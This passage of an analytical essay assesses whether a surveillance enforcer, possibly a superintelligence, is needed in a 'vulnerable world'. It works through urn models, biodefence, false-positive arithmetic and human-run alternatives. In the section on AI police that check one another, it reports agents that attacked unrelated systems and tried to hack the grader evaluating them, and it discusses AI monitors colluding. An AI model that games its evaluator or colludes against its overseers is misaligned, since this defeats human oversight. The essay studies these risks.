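Keeping the map secret would bring back the problem in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, where clever outsiders can infer where to look from a sudden ban on nuclear physics. A coarse map would be safer because it could mark a broad field for caution, such as making pathogens more contagious, without describing any weapon. But it would miss unexpected dangers, which are the hardest to protect a vulnerable world against.

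### A friendly world

Many people who are relaxed about these risks assume, often without saying so, that the Friendly World Hypothesis is true and a black ball is extremely unlikely to turn up. Nielsen, who named the hypothesis, implicitly believed it for most of his life. He thought society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications, such as leaded gasoline and asbestos. He thinks that attitude made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but the last hundred years of science have made him doubt the hypothesis. He notices that many technology enthusiasts treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

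Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both are about every technology that people might ever invent. But the example of fire suggests that a world's friendliness can change. If vulnerability depends on immune systems, buildings and institutions as well as physics, people can make their world friendlier before anyone discovers the dangerous technology.

Nielsen doesn't expect markets alone to provide enough safety. Much of it is a public good, so whoever pays for it receives only a small share of the benefit and buys too little. He suggests new financial instruments and taxes on technologies that harm third parties, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". He suspects there are ways out of a vulnerable world other than Bostrom's, but doesn't yet know which is most promising.

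### Tabarrok's urn with antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that fast, unrestricted invention can lower the chance of ruin even if the urn contains black balls. In his model, drawing one ball can change how dangerous another is, as a cheap vaccine can make an engineered virus harmless. He then assumes that every black ball has its own antidote among the white ones, and that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe. Under these assumptions, the only danger is drawing the balls in the wrong order.

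A small version of the model shows how this works. An urn holds *N* balls, of which one is black, one is its antidote and the rest are harmless. People draw at random, and the black ball destroys them unless the antidote is already out or comes out with it. If they draw one ball at a time, the chance of ruin is one half. If they draw *k* at a time, the two may come out together, and the chance of ruin falls to

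½ × (*N* − *k*) / (*N* − 1).

Tabarrok argues for broad progress, with many people exploring different directions at once. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which one is a dangerous technology and another is the defence against it. If balls are drawn one at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous one comes out before the defence. Drawing ten at a time lowers that chance to 45 per cent, and drawing 50 at a time lowers it to 25 per cent, because the two are more likely to come out together.

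His argument for speed adds a grace period. Suppose people draw one ball at a time, and civilization can survive the next *L* draws after a black ball appears. The chance of ruin is then (*N* − *L*)(*N* − *L* − 1) / 2*N*(*N* − 1). With 100 balls and a grace period of five years, the results are:

| Balls drawn per year | Draws in the grace period | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45 per cent |
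| 2 | 10 | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 50 | 12 per cent |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |

Faster invention helps a great deal here, but only because the grace period is fixed at five years. Faster science would probably also help attackers master the dangerous technology sooner. If the grace period shrinks in proportion to the speed of invention, *L* stays the same and speed doesn't help. Risk also accumulates with each black ball. If each carries an independent 12 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving ten is only about 27 per cent.

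A commenter under the essay raised a more basic problem. An antidote has to be deployed everywhere after it is invented, because one release can start an epidemic but a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that relative cost is what matters. If a virus costs its maker $5 per infection, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He added that his premise holds if "antidote" means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball when both appear together.

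That definition assumes what is in dispute. The model works only if every black ball has an antidote that is affordable and quick to deploy, and Bostrom's point about technological maturity is that some may have none. Tabarrok relies on the general power of technology and on his estimate that at most about one ball in 500 million is black. But a huge number of white balls doesn't help if none of them counters the black one.

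His criticism of selective restraint is stronger. He argues that regulators can't block one technology without blocking others, which may include some that would protect against dangerous ones. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want cheaper nuclear power, but might not stop North Korea. This is a good objection to bans that depend on voluntary obedience, but it has less force against a funder who declines to pay for dangerous research.

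### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants to accelerate defence in particular. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't find the right direction by itself. He calls his programme d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains that it aims to shift the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. He presents Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of how safety without decentralization could look, and objects that the central authority is often the source of the risk.

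Buterin applied the idea to the vulnerable world hypothesis in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone. He complains that discussions of the hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could prevent disaster. He would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than track down every potential attacker ("hunt down all the wolves").

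Buterin was especially persuaded by the criticism that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build defences, so people must also slow the dangerous work. He would start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permit. The permit would cover every chip or none, so the signatories could not favour one country.

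Selectively restraining advanced AI is a serious alternative to policing everyone, though it would still need an unusual degree of international agreement. It works only because advanced AI depends on specialized hardware, and it would not work against a weapon that people could make from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries.

By November 2026, Buterin seemed to have lost faith in restraint. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that Buterin considers it hopeless to try to slow AI and fears a kind of safety that protects only a few. In his latest essay, he attacks "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks the plan could cause mistrust among those same laboratories. EconoTimes' *Vitalik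 Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he wants distributed defences, wider access to open models, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

Open access to AI models makes sense as a precaution against one dominant company, government or machine. It is much riskier against lone attackers, because the model that helps a town design its defences is also available to anyone trying to get past them. Buterin's programme depends on defenders turning the same AI into protection faster than attackers turn it into weapons.

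A commenter under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that AI systems would be designing the defences, and that the best systems, if allied, could withhold crucial defences or build them badly. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* expresses doubt that a culture of building only the right technologies would still exist in 2200. An enforcer would also have to last that long, but it would not depend on each generation of engineers choosing restraint.

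### Screening, clean air and early warning

Biology is the most important test, since a pathogen is the most likely cheap weapon that could kill billions. The earliest chance to stop one is at the companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This resembles the control of uranium but is easier to evade, because screening can only catch a sequence that somebody recognizes as dangerous, and an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't check or a laboratory with its own synthesis machine.

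Customers may also disguise themselves. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Some may only have wanted access from a place where Claude isn't available, but the cases still show that location checks are easy to evade.

Other defences work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* favours much better protective equipment, air filters and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that disables airborne microbes in occupied rooms. Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he gives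 a range of 10 to 20.

Buterin says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an epidemic shrinks only when that number falls below one. A tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, while a twentyfold cut would bring it below one.

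The estimate also assumes that the equipment is installed nearly everywhere. If air cleaning cuts transmission fourfold in the buildings that have it, but only half of transmission happens there, the overall cut is 1.6-fold and the combined factor drops from 18 to about 7. That would still stop the original strain of Covid, but not measles. Cost will therefore matter a great deal. In the discussion under *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, one participant calculates that ultraviolet lamps inside air ducts cost much more per unit of clean air than filters or far-UVC. Another asks what far-UVC would cost in Nigeria, which matters because an epidemic can start wherever the air is still dirty.

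Early detection gives other defences more time to work. If infections double every three days, a warning 30 days sooner comes when about a thousandth as many people are infected. Standard PCR tests detect known genetic sequences, so finding a new pathogen requires sequencing whatever is in the air or wastewater. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket air testers can recognize a new virus a day after it is identified. Filtered air has already slowed the disease, and it dies out even though only 60 per cent of people wear masks and stay at home when they should. The scenario is fictional, but its defences don't require monitoring what people do at home.

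Defences can also prevent devastation without stopping an epidemic. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease eventually reaches about 94 per cent of people if each case infects three others. If defences cut that number to 1.2, it reaches about 31 per cent, so it would have to be three times as deadly to kill as many people. Buterin adds that a high chance that an attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. It wouldn't deter the apocalyptic residual, who have accepted their own destruction.

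Buterin admits that his case does not cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might not recognize them, and they could spread through soil and water as well as from person to person. The best protection is not to create them, which is a form of selective restraint.

### Who finds the software flaws first?

Software is easier to defend than the human body because a developer can correct a flaw once and send the fix to everyone at almost no cost. Buterin thinks the long-run balance strongly favours defence. Developers can remove bugs before release if their AI is as good at finding them as the attackers' AI. He accepts that an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder would win at first, and he expects some flaws to remain, for instance where people's intentions are too complicated to specify. By his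 own account, he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

A fix for software already in use protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose developers use AI to find a serious flaw in a program that runs most websites, and release a fix before anyone has attacked. If attackers need five days to turn the fix into a working attack, and sites update once a month on days spread evenly across the month, about five sites in six will still be exposed when the attacks begin. Hardly any will be exposed if every site updates within a day. AI could also shorten the time attackers need.

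Defenders therefore have to find the flaw first and also protect systems before attacks begin. The best evidence on whether they usually manage this would be a record, for many AI-found flaws, of when the fix came out, when attacks began and how many systems were still unprotected by then.

Even if attackers won the race against defenders, they would probably not devastate civilization in Bostrom's sense. To do that, they would have to disable power, water or food supplies across much of the world and keep them disabled despite repairs.

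### Which black balls could defence handle?

The table sorts the main cases by what might protect the world without watching everyone.

| Black ball | Most promising protection | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne pathogen | Clean air, early warning, vaccines | Patchy coverage or slow deployment |
| Weapon that needs a scarce material | Control of the material | A new method that doesn't need it |
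| Attack on vital software | Bug-finding before release, fast updates | Attackers with much better AI |
| "Worse global warming" | Clean energy that costs less than fossil fuel | No such energy source |
| Mirror life | Agreement not to create it | One laboratory that goes ahead |
| "Surprising strangelets" | Not doing the experiment | Nobody suspects the danger |
| "Easy nukes" | Very little | Instant harm, common ingredients |

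Defence works best against harms that have to spread, because each infection or break-in is another chance to stop them. Selective restraint is most effective when a weapon depends on something rare. Neither works against "easy nukes", since the explosion does its damage at once and the ingredients are in every home. Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings and a population that lives far apart, which would mean abandoning cities.

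The third premise is therefore true if the goal is protection against anything the urn might contain. It is unproven for pathogens, the nearest thing to a real candidate for a black ball, and could become false if governments paid for clean air and early warning on a large scale. Those measures would also reduce flu and other ordinary diseases, so they would be useful even if the urn held no black ball.

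The case for stopping every attempt in advance is strongest for weapons that are cheap, made from common materials and immediately destructive. Nobody has discovered such a weapon, but if somebody did, each attempt that the police missed could destroy a city.

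## Could a superintelligence stop nearly every attempt?

If somebody discovers a cheap weapon with no effective defence, safety depends on catching the people who try to use it. The fourth premise of the case for an enforcer is that somebody must then stop nearly every attempt, everywhere. The fifth includes the claim that a superintelligence, and nothing less, could do this. Both claims depend on what share of attempts the enforcer must stop.

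### One failure in a million

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, or 10,000 in a century, and each would devastate civilization if nobody stopped it. If the enforcer has an independent probability *q* of missing each attempt, the chance that it misses none is (1 − *q*)^10,000. For that chance to be 99 per cent, *q* must be about one in a million.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected misses in a century | Chance of surviving the century |
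|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99.9 per cent | 10 | 0.005 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 99.999 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 99.9999 per cent | 0.01 | 99 per cent |

A police force that stopped 999 plots in every 1,000 would be a triumph by ordinary standards, and here it would almost certainly fail.

The figure of 100 attempts is an illustration. With one attempt a year, the enforcer could miss one in 10,000, and with one a century, it could miss one in 100. If only one attempt in 20 would work if nobody stopped it, the enforcer could miss 20 times as many. A reliable enforcer might also reduce the number of attempts. The apocalyptic residual doesn't fear punishment, but some of its members might not bother with a plan that was sure to fail.

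The standard is also much lower for weapons that destroy one city at a time. If 8,200 people each tried to kill a million, stopping just over 85 per cent of them would keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. Few people would call that success, since even stopping 99 per cent would leave 82 cities destroyed. But near-perfection is strictly required only against weapons like a pathogen, where one release is enough to cross the threshold.

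### How long, how visible, how distinctive?

Bostrom noted that whether police can intercept an attack depends on how long, visible and distinctive its preparations are. In a simple model, the enforcer has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a plot on each day of preparation. A plot that takes a year to prepare would escape notice with a probability of 0.95^365, or about one in 135 million, which is far better than the standard requires. A plot that takes a week would escape 70 per cent of the time. Preparation would have to last about 270 days to bring the failure rate down to one in a million.

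In practice, however, the chances of detecting a plot on different days aren't independent. A team working in a cellar that no sensor reaches is as well hidden on day 300 as on day one. If one plot in 1,000 is hidden this way, the enforcer will miss at least that share, however good its software is. At 100 attempts a year, civilization will then almost certainly not last the century. Meeting the one-in-a-million standard therefore requires, first of all, sensors nearly everywhere.

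Bostrom's third condition remains even with complete coverage. A year of work on a pathogen can look very much like a year of work on a vaccine, and the enforcer has to tell them apart.

### Eight million false alarms

In a world of 8.2 billion people, Bostrom's guess of one undeterrable person in a million gives 8,200 plotters. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about 8.2 million. Even if it also found every plotter, it would flag 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one.

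Bostrom's figure of 100 innocent people jailed for every plotter would mean about 820,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within this ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 innocent people. If it caught only half the plotters, the limit would be one in 20,000.

He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. This is nearly the same trade-off, because a group of people who each pose a 1 per cent risk contains, on average, 99 innocent people for each plotter.

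Bostrom's "freedom tag" would classify its wearer's behaviour continuously, so its false-alarm rate per check would have to be far lower than the acceptable yearly rate of wrongful accusations. Even with just one independent check a day, keeping wrongful accusations to one in 10,000 people a year would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 3.65 million per check.

The harm also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Spending one working day investigating each of 8.2 million people would occupy about 37,000 full-time staff for a year, which the world could afford. Jailing all 8.2 million would be monstrous. Bostrom suggests the milder policy of only barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment and materials. This might work for a pathogen, although it could end a wrongly flagged biologist's career. It would do nothing in the "easy nukes" world, where everyone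 has the materials.

A second check that cleared 99 per cent of the 8.2 million innocent people wrongly flagged would leave about 82,000, or ten for each plotter. But every extra check could also clear a plotter by mistake. If each of two checks correctly flags 99.9 per cent of plotters, and the enforcer acts only on people flagged by both, it misses about one plotter in 500. The enforcer would have to miss no more than one plotter in a million while wrongly accusing no more than one innocent person in 10,000. It could easily meet either target alone, by flagging everyone or by flagging nobody.

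### Learning from attacks that hardly ever happen

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered looking for terrorists by data mining, or searching large databases for patterns that predict behaviour. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that this could not work. Credit card companies can learn what fraud looks like from many thousands of cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each one is different. A system with no pattern to look for can only search for unusual behaviour, and a terrorist can defeat it by acting normally.

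Mistakes also have far worse consequences. Schneier points out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about a credit card leads only to a phone call. False leads about terrorism can take up investigators' time for years. According to Vice, an FBI official joked in 2006 that tips from the National Security Agency's wiretaps meant more "calls to Pizza Hut".

Jonas and Harper give the example of a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, made soon after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including their ethnicity and religion. His final list had 1,200 names, and five of them were hijackers, so there were 239 other people for each hijacker, more than twice Bostrom's ratio. The list missed the other 14 of the 19 hijackers. Asher also had the advantage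 of already knowing who had carried out the attacks and how.

Jonas and Harper present this as a failure, and it was a failure as a list of people to arrest. It looks better as a guide to whom detectives should investigate first, because the hijackers' share of the list was about 66,000 times their share of the American population. The serious objection is that the criteria benefit from hindsight and might have found nobody in the next plot.

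The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) draws a similar line between guiding investigators and replacing them. Its committee thought data mining could help people decide where to send scarce investigators, but called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable". It also found that the scientific support for inferring mental states from behaviour and bodily signs was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent. In *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (2017), Munk reviewed the literature on predicting attacks and still found practical and statistical problems. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of people while searching for one terrorist in ten million would produce the ratio in Munk's title.

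Some experts were less pessimistic. Taipale (2007) told the United States Senate that many critics of data mining had misunderstood it. Vice reports that Taipale accused Jonas and Harper of "pseudo-technical" arguments. Other experts thought more data and better tuning could greatly reduce false alarms.

Some of the old objections are weaker now. The National Research Council complained that most data on terrorists consisted of free text, video and audio, which computers handled poorly at the time but current AI handles well. Greater intelligence can't fully make up for the shortage of past attacks to learn from. A more intelligent system can learn more from each example, but it can't test itself on thousands of real plots, because there haven't been that many. So nobody could confirm an error rate of one in a million before relying on the system.

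### A warning that nobody passed on

AI companies already run a limited form of mass monitoring. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence. Trained staff then review flagged accounts in context, partly because the software may not fully capture a user's intent. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

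In June 2025, this monitoring flagged a user whom Canadian police later accused of killing eight people and injuring about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Lawsuits described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

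The case is one correct alarm picked out after the event. A supporter of the enforcer could say that the software flagged the suspect, people failed to act, and a machine with authority to act might have saved eight lives. But judging the system requires knowing how many other users it flagged for similar conversations and how many of them ever hurt anyone. A rule loose enough to send the police to this suspect would have sent them to many of those users too.

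OpenAI has loosened its rule for referring users to law enforcement, reasoning that a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. We cannot judge accuracy from that total without also knowing how many referrals led police to a real plan and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without raising an alarm.

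### What greater intelligence would add

A superintelligence would probably be much better than human detectives at combining clues. To raise the probability that someone is a plotter from one in a million to Bostrom's 1 per cent, the evidence must be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among innocent people. Four independent clues would be enough if each were ten times as common among plotters. The clues might be in the records of four different countries, where no human detective would put them together. However, clues often share an innocent cause. A microbiologist buys laboratory equipment, reads about pathogens, orders DNA and works alone at night, all because of one job, so those four clues together are little stronger as evidence than one.

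Combining records could have helped uncover the September 2001 plot. Before the attacks, American agencies knew that two of the hijackers had links to al-Qaeda. One was listed in the San Diego telephone directory, and the FBI assigned a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, to find the other. Jonas and Harper argue that investigators could have followed these two men to others in the plot. A machine with access to all the records would hardly have missed them. But it would have started from known suspects with many connections, and a lone attacker doesn't provide that starting point.

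One proposal for protecting privacy would make this harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories, but leaves open the conditions under which such surveillance could work. A monitor whose memory is wiped each night can't connect a purchase in March with an experiment in June. To do that, it would have to keep some record of suspicious activity, which would need protection too.

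The best reason to want a superintelligence for this job is probably that it could anticipate new weapons. The National Research Council accepted that analysts can sometimes identify a suspicious pattern with no historical precedent by thinking through the steps an attack would require. A superintelligence might take this much further by discovering a new route to a weapon before any human did, working out which steps were unavoidable, and watching for them. It would then need fewer past attacks to learn from, which answers part of Jonas and Harper's objection.

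It could also respond faster, within physical limits. Software can raise an alarm within a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about eight kilometres in five minutes. Reaching any point in France within that time would require more than 2,500 bases. Goertzel's AI Nanny might already have robots in the room, but somebody would have to build and install them first. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues more generally that a superintelligence would not necessarily be all-seeing and that, however intelligent it is, its physical tools would take time to make. That argument concerns defending people against a hostile superintelligence, but it applies equally to a friendly one trying to protect them.

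Even a superintelligence can't recover information that no sensor recorded, or read a decision that a person hasn't yet made. If someone will decide tonight to destroy a city, the enforcer can at most estimate this morning that people in similar circumstances are unusually dangerous. If it detained people based on such estimates, it would imprison many innocent people.

Judging intent matters less when a weapon requires something rare. The National Research Council notes that capability is easier to judge than intent because it shows in purchases and training. An enforcer could watch everyone who had the equipment to make a dangerous pathogen and largely ignore what they believed. In the "easy nukes" world, everybody has the capability, so only intent separates a plotter from someone repairing a lamp. That intent may not become visible until minutes before the explosion. Greater intelligence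 would therefore help least against easily made weapons, which are the strongest reason to want an enforcer.

### Could it restrain states and rival AIs?

False alarms are a much smaller problem with governments. There are only about 200 states, and a large weapons programme needs factories, staff and years of work, so the enforcer could inspect all of them. But a state can resist in ways that a lone plotter can't. After finding a nuclear arsenal, the enforcer would still need to disable it before anyone could launch it, or persuade the government to give it up.

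Building that ability could be dangerous. Bostrom cites a former American commander who said the United States could at one time locate Soviet missile submarines individually. He also notes that progress in sensors, AI and drones now threatens the nuclear deterrents of weaker states. An enforcer would need the same sensors, and if one country controlled them before the enforcer was ready, they could create the "safe first strike" vulnerability that the enforcer was meant to remove.

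Other states might not wait for that to happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. An enforcer built by one country would be an obvious target. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have historically gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but gives reasons to doubt that they would do so here. One is that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this becomes less likely as the machine gets closer to working.

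Once running, rival AIs would be harder to assess than human plotters. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) considers AI "policing agents" that would watch other AI systems and intervene when their behaviour crossed a set risk threshold. Automated cybersecurity tools already do something similar, removing malicious software faster than people could. But many AI systems are so opaque that it is difficult to define abnormal behaviour.

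Goertzel's critics asked how the AI Nanny would recognize a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. He replied by comparing the AI Nanny to a person supervising chimpanzees. That is a fair answer while people are still designing the rival, because the AI Nanny is more intelligent than they are. It fails if the rival is already running in secret and has caught up with the AI Nanny, which is more likely because Goertzel wants to stop the AI Nanny from rapidly improving its own intelligence. The enforcer would therefore have to find rival AIs while people were still building them. That is feasible as long as building one takes a large data centre, but it would become much harder if better algorithms let people do it on ordinary computers.

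## Could humans do the policing with weaker AI?

The fifth premise is that only a superintelligence with worldwide authority could stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction. Human police would fail at this with today's tools, but they could use much better AI without giving it any authority. Such an AI might outperform people at particular jobs, such as spotting a pathogen project in a list of purchases, but it would not far exceed them in nearly every field, and it would act on human orders. If some arrangement like this would protect the world about as well as the enforcer, the premise is false.

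### National surveillance under a treaty

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, humans do the policing with weaker AI. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide what to do. Each state could run its own version under a treaty that obliges every state to have one.

Human review takes time. Suppose a drone sent automatically would reach a suspect five minutes after an alarm, but an officer who checked the footage first would delay it by two minutes. The delay would matter only if the weapon would go off between five and seven minutes after the alarm. Any earlier and the automatic drone would also be too late, while any later and both would arrive in time. Officers could also approve some responses in advance, such as letting software lock a laboratory's doors. A fast response requires automation, but the software doesn't have to be superintelligent.

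The need for about 200 states to take part is a bigger weakness. If each state has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting its system lapse, perhaps through a coup or a budget cut, the chance that all 200 systems keep working for the year is 13 per cent. With a 0.1 per cent chance each, it is 82 per cent. A lapse would lead to catastrophe only if an attacker noticed it and got there in time. A single worldwide machine would avoid these gaps between countries, but a fault in it could leave every country exposed at once.

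International inspectors could test each national system by staging mock plots and counting how many it caught. About 3,000 catches in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system misses fewer than one in 1,000. Confirming a miss rate below one in a million would take about three million mock plots, and real plotters might behave differently. Tests of a superintelligence would have the same limits.

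The inspectors would also need a way to deal with a state that failed the test. Turchin and colleagues considered a United Nations agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They concluded that it would need much tighter and swifter controls than the nuclear agency and the power to use force, and would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" designed to contain AI. An agency that supervised the surveillance of every household would need at least as much power. Policing without a superintelligence therefore still requires a strong world authority, run by people.

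### Guarding laboratories and chips

Preventing some dangers doesn't require watching everyone. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 830,000 people have the access needed to attempt a biological attack. A system that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about 830 of them, compared with more than eight million if it watched all of humanity. If plotters are as rare among these people as among everyone else, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each plotter. But 70 investigators, each spending a month per case, could get through all 830 cases in a year, and a month is long enough to check what a suspect keeps in the freezer.

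Controls on advanced AI could be even narrower. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments first require companies to report, in a standard way, how much computing power they use to train and run their models. Governments would then cap both amounts by law and through security features built into the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Only a handful of companies make the specialized hardware, so inspectors would have few places to check.

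Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would still allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it lacks that combination and people can control it. Software that searches laboratory records for signs of a weapon could be such a tool, because it doesn't need broad knowledge of the world or the freedom to act. His policy could therefore let human police use this software while stopping anyone from building a superintelligent enforcer.

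Controls on chips will weaken if algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search office buildings as well as large data centres. Controls of this type also require someone to know which domain is dangerous, so they offer no protection against a weapon discovered in a field nobody was monitoring.

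### AI police that check one another

Turchin and colleagues describe one class of solutions in which a balance between many AIs prevents any rogue AI from taking over. People could use a similar network against human plots. Several AI monitors from different developers would examine the same data, check one another's work and report to human investigators.

Suppose each of three monitors misses 1 per cent of plots. If their mistakes are independent and any one of them can raise the alarm, the network misses one plot in a million. If an alarm requires two of the three to flag a plot, the network misses about one in 3,400 but produces far fewer false accusations. In practice, monitors trained on similar data will miss some of the same plots, and adding more such monitors won't catch them.

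The monitors might also collude against the people they work for. *A Criminology of Machines* cites research in which interacting AI agents behaved in deviant or unlawful ways that nobody had intended, and real scandals in which pricing algorithms colluded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a more alarming incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them.

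That attempt on the grader matters most here, because a police network depends on its members reporting one another. A network of copies of one model would be especially vulnerable. Using different developers and separate hardware should help, as should human investigators who can take any one monitor offline without shutting down the rest. Nobody has yet shown that such a network would be reliable enough to protect civilization.

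### Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that leaves them at least as free as they are today and still suppresses catastrophic risks. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, since he doesn't think a mathematical proof about the real world is possible.

Nielsen is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to do. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, yet serious abuse appears to be extremely rare. He adds that most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives and often face no effective competition. He sees this as good news, because designers have not yet tried some obvious ways to prevent abuse.

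Torres wanted a friendly superintelligence because people could trust it with the surveillance. Nielsen reverses this order. He would build trustworthy surveillance first, and he expects it to lead to safe superintelligence because it would detect dangerous AI projects. He prefers this to proving that a particular AI is safe, because such a proof doesn't help if somebody else builds an unsafe one.

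Nielsen acknowledges that this is so far a research question, not a design. The comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks, because Apple's customers can switch to another phone, and the company has no power to imprison them or duty to find the one person in a million who wants to destroy a city. The proposal also contains a tension, since Nielsen thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly but hopes competition would make it safer. Rival organisations might compete to find faults in a single system, but that would not let people choose who watches them.

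### Can a time limit be made to hold?

Another way to keep people in charge is to make any new global authority temporary. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), because he thinks advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. Major new laws and institutions would have to be reauthorized after, say, 20 years. If AI were changing the world very quickly, the period could instead end after a certain amount of computation. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years.

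MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the arrangement took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is good evidence that a time limit makes an agreement easier to reach, but much weaker evidence that a powerful body will give up its power, since Intelsat ran satellites and did no policing, and a permanent version replaced the interim one.

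American surveillance law provides a closer test. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set several of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then repeatedly extended them, and the FBI's expanded power to demand business records did not lapse until March 2020, 14 years late. The limit eventually worked because Congress, rather than the FBI, decided whether to renew the power.

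A time limit on a global authority would work only if someone could enforce it. Member states could keep their own police and courts, control the authority's budget and hold keys that its sensors need to work. The system would then shut down unless enough states renewed it. Under Buterin's proposed chip permits, chips would stop each week unless the signatories approved another week. Goertzel's 200-year limit on his AI Nanny has no such safeguard, and by then nobody else might be strong enough to remove the machine.

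Even an enforceable time limit has a serious drawback in a vulnerable world, because the danger returns if people can still make the weapon when the authority expires. Members would then have to keep renewing the authority, often relying on its own account of the threat. Temporary policing makes most sense as a way to gain time until a vaccine or other defence is ready, but it can't be the whole answer to a weapon that will never have a defence.

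### Limiting superintelligence by agreement

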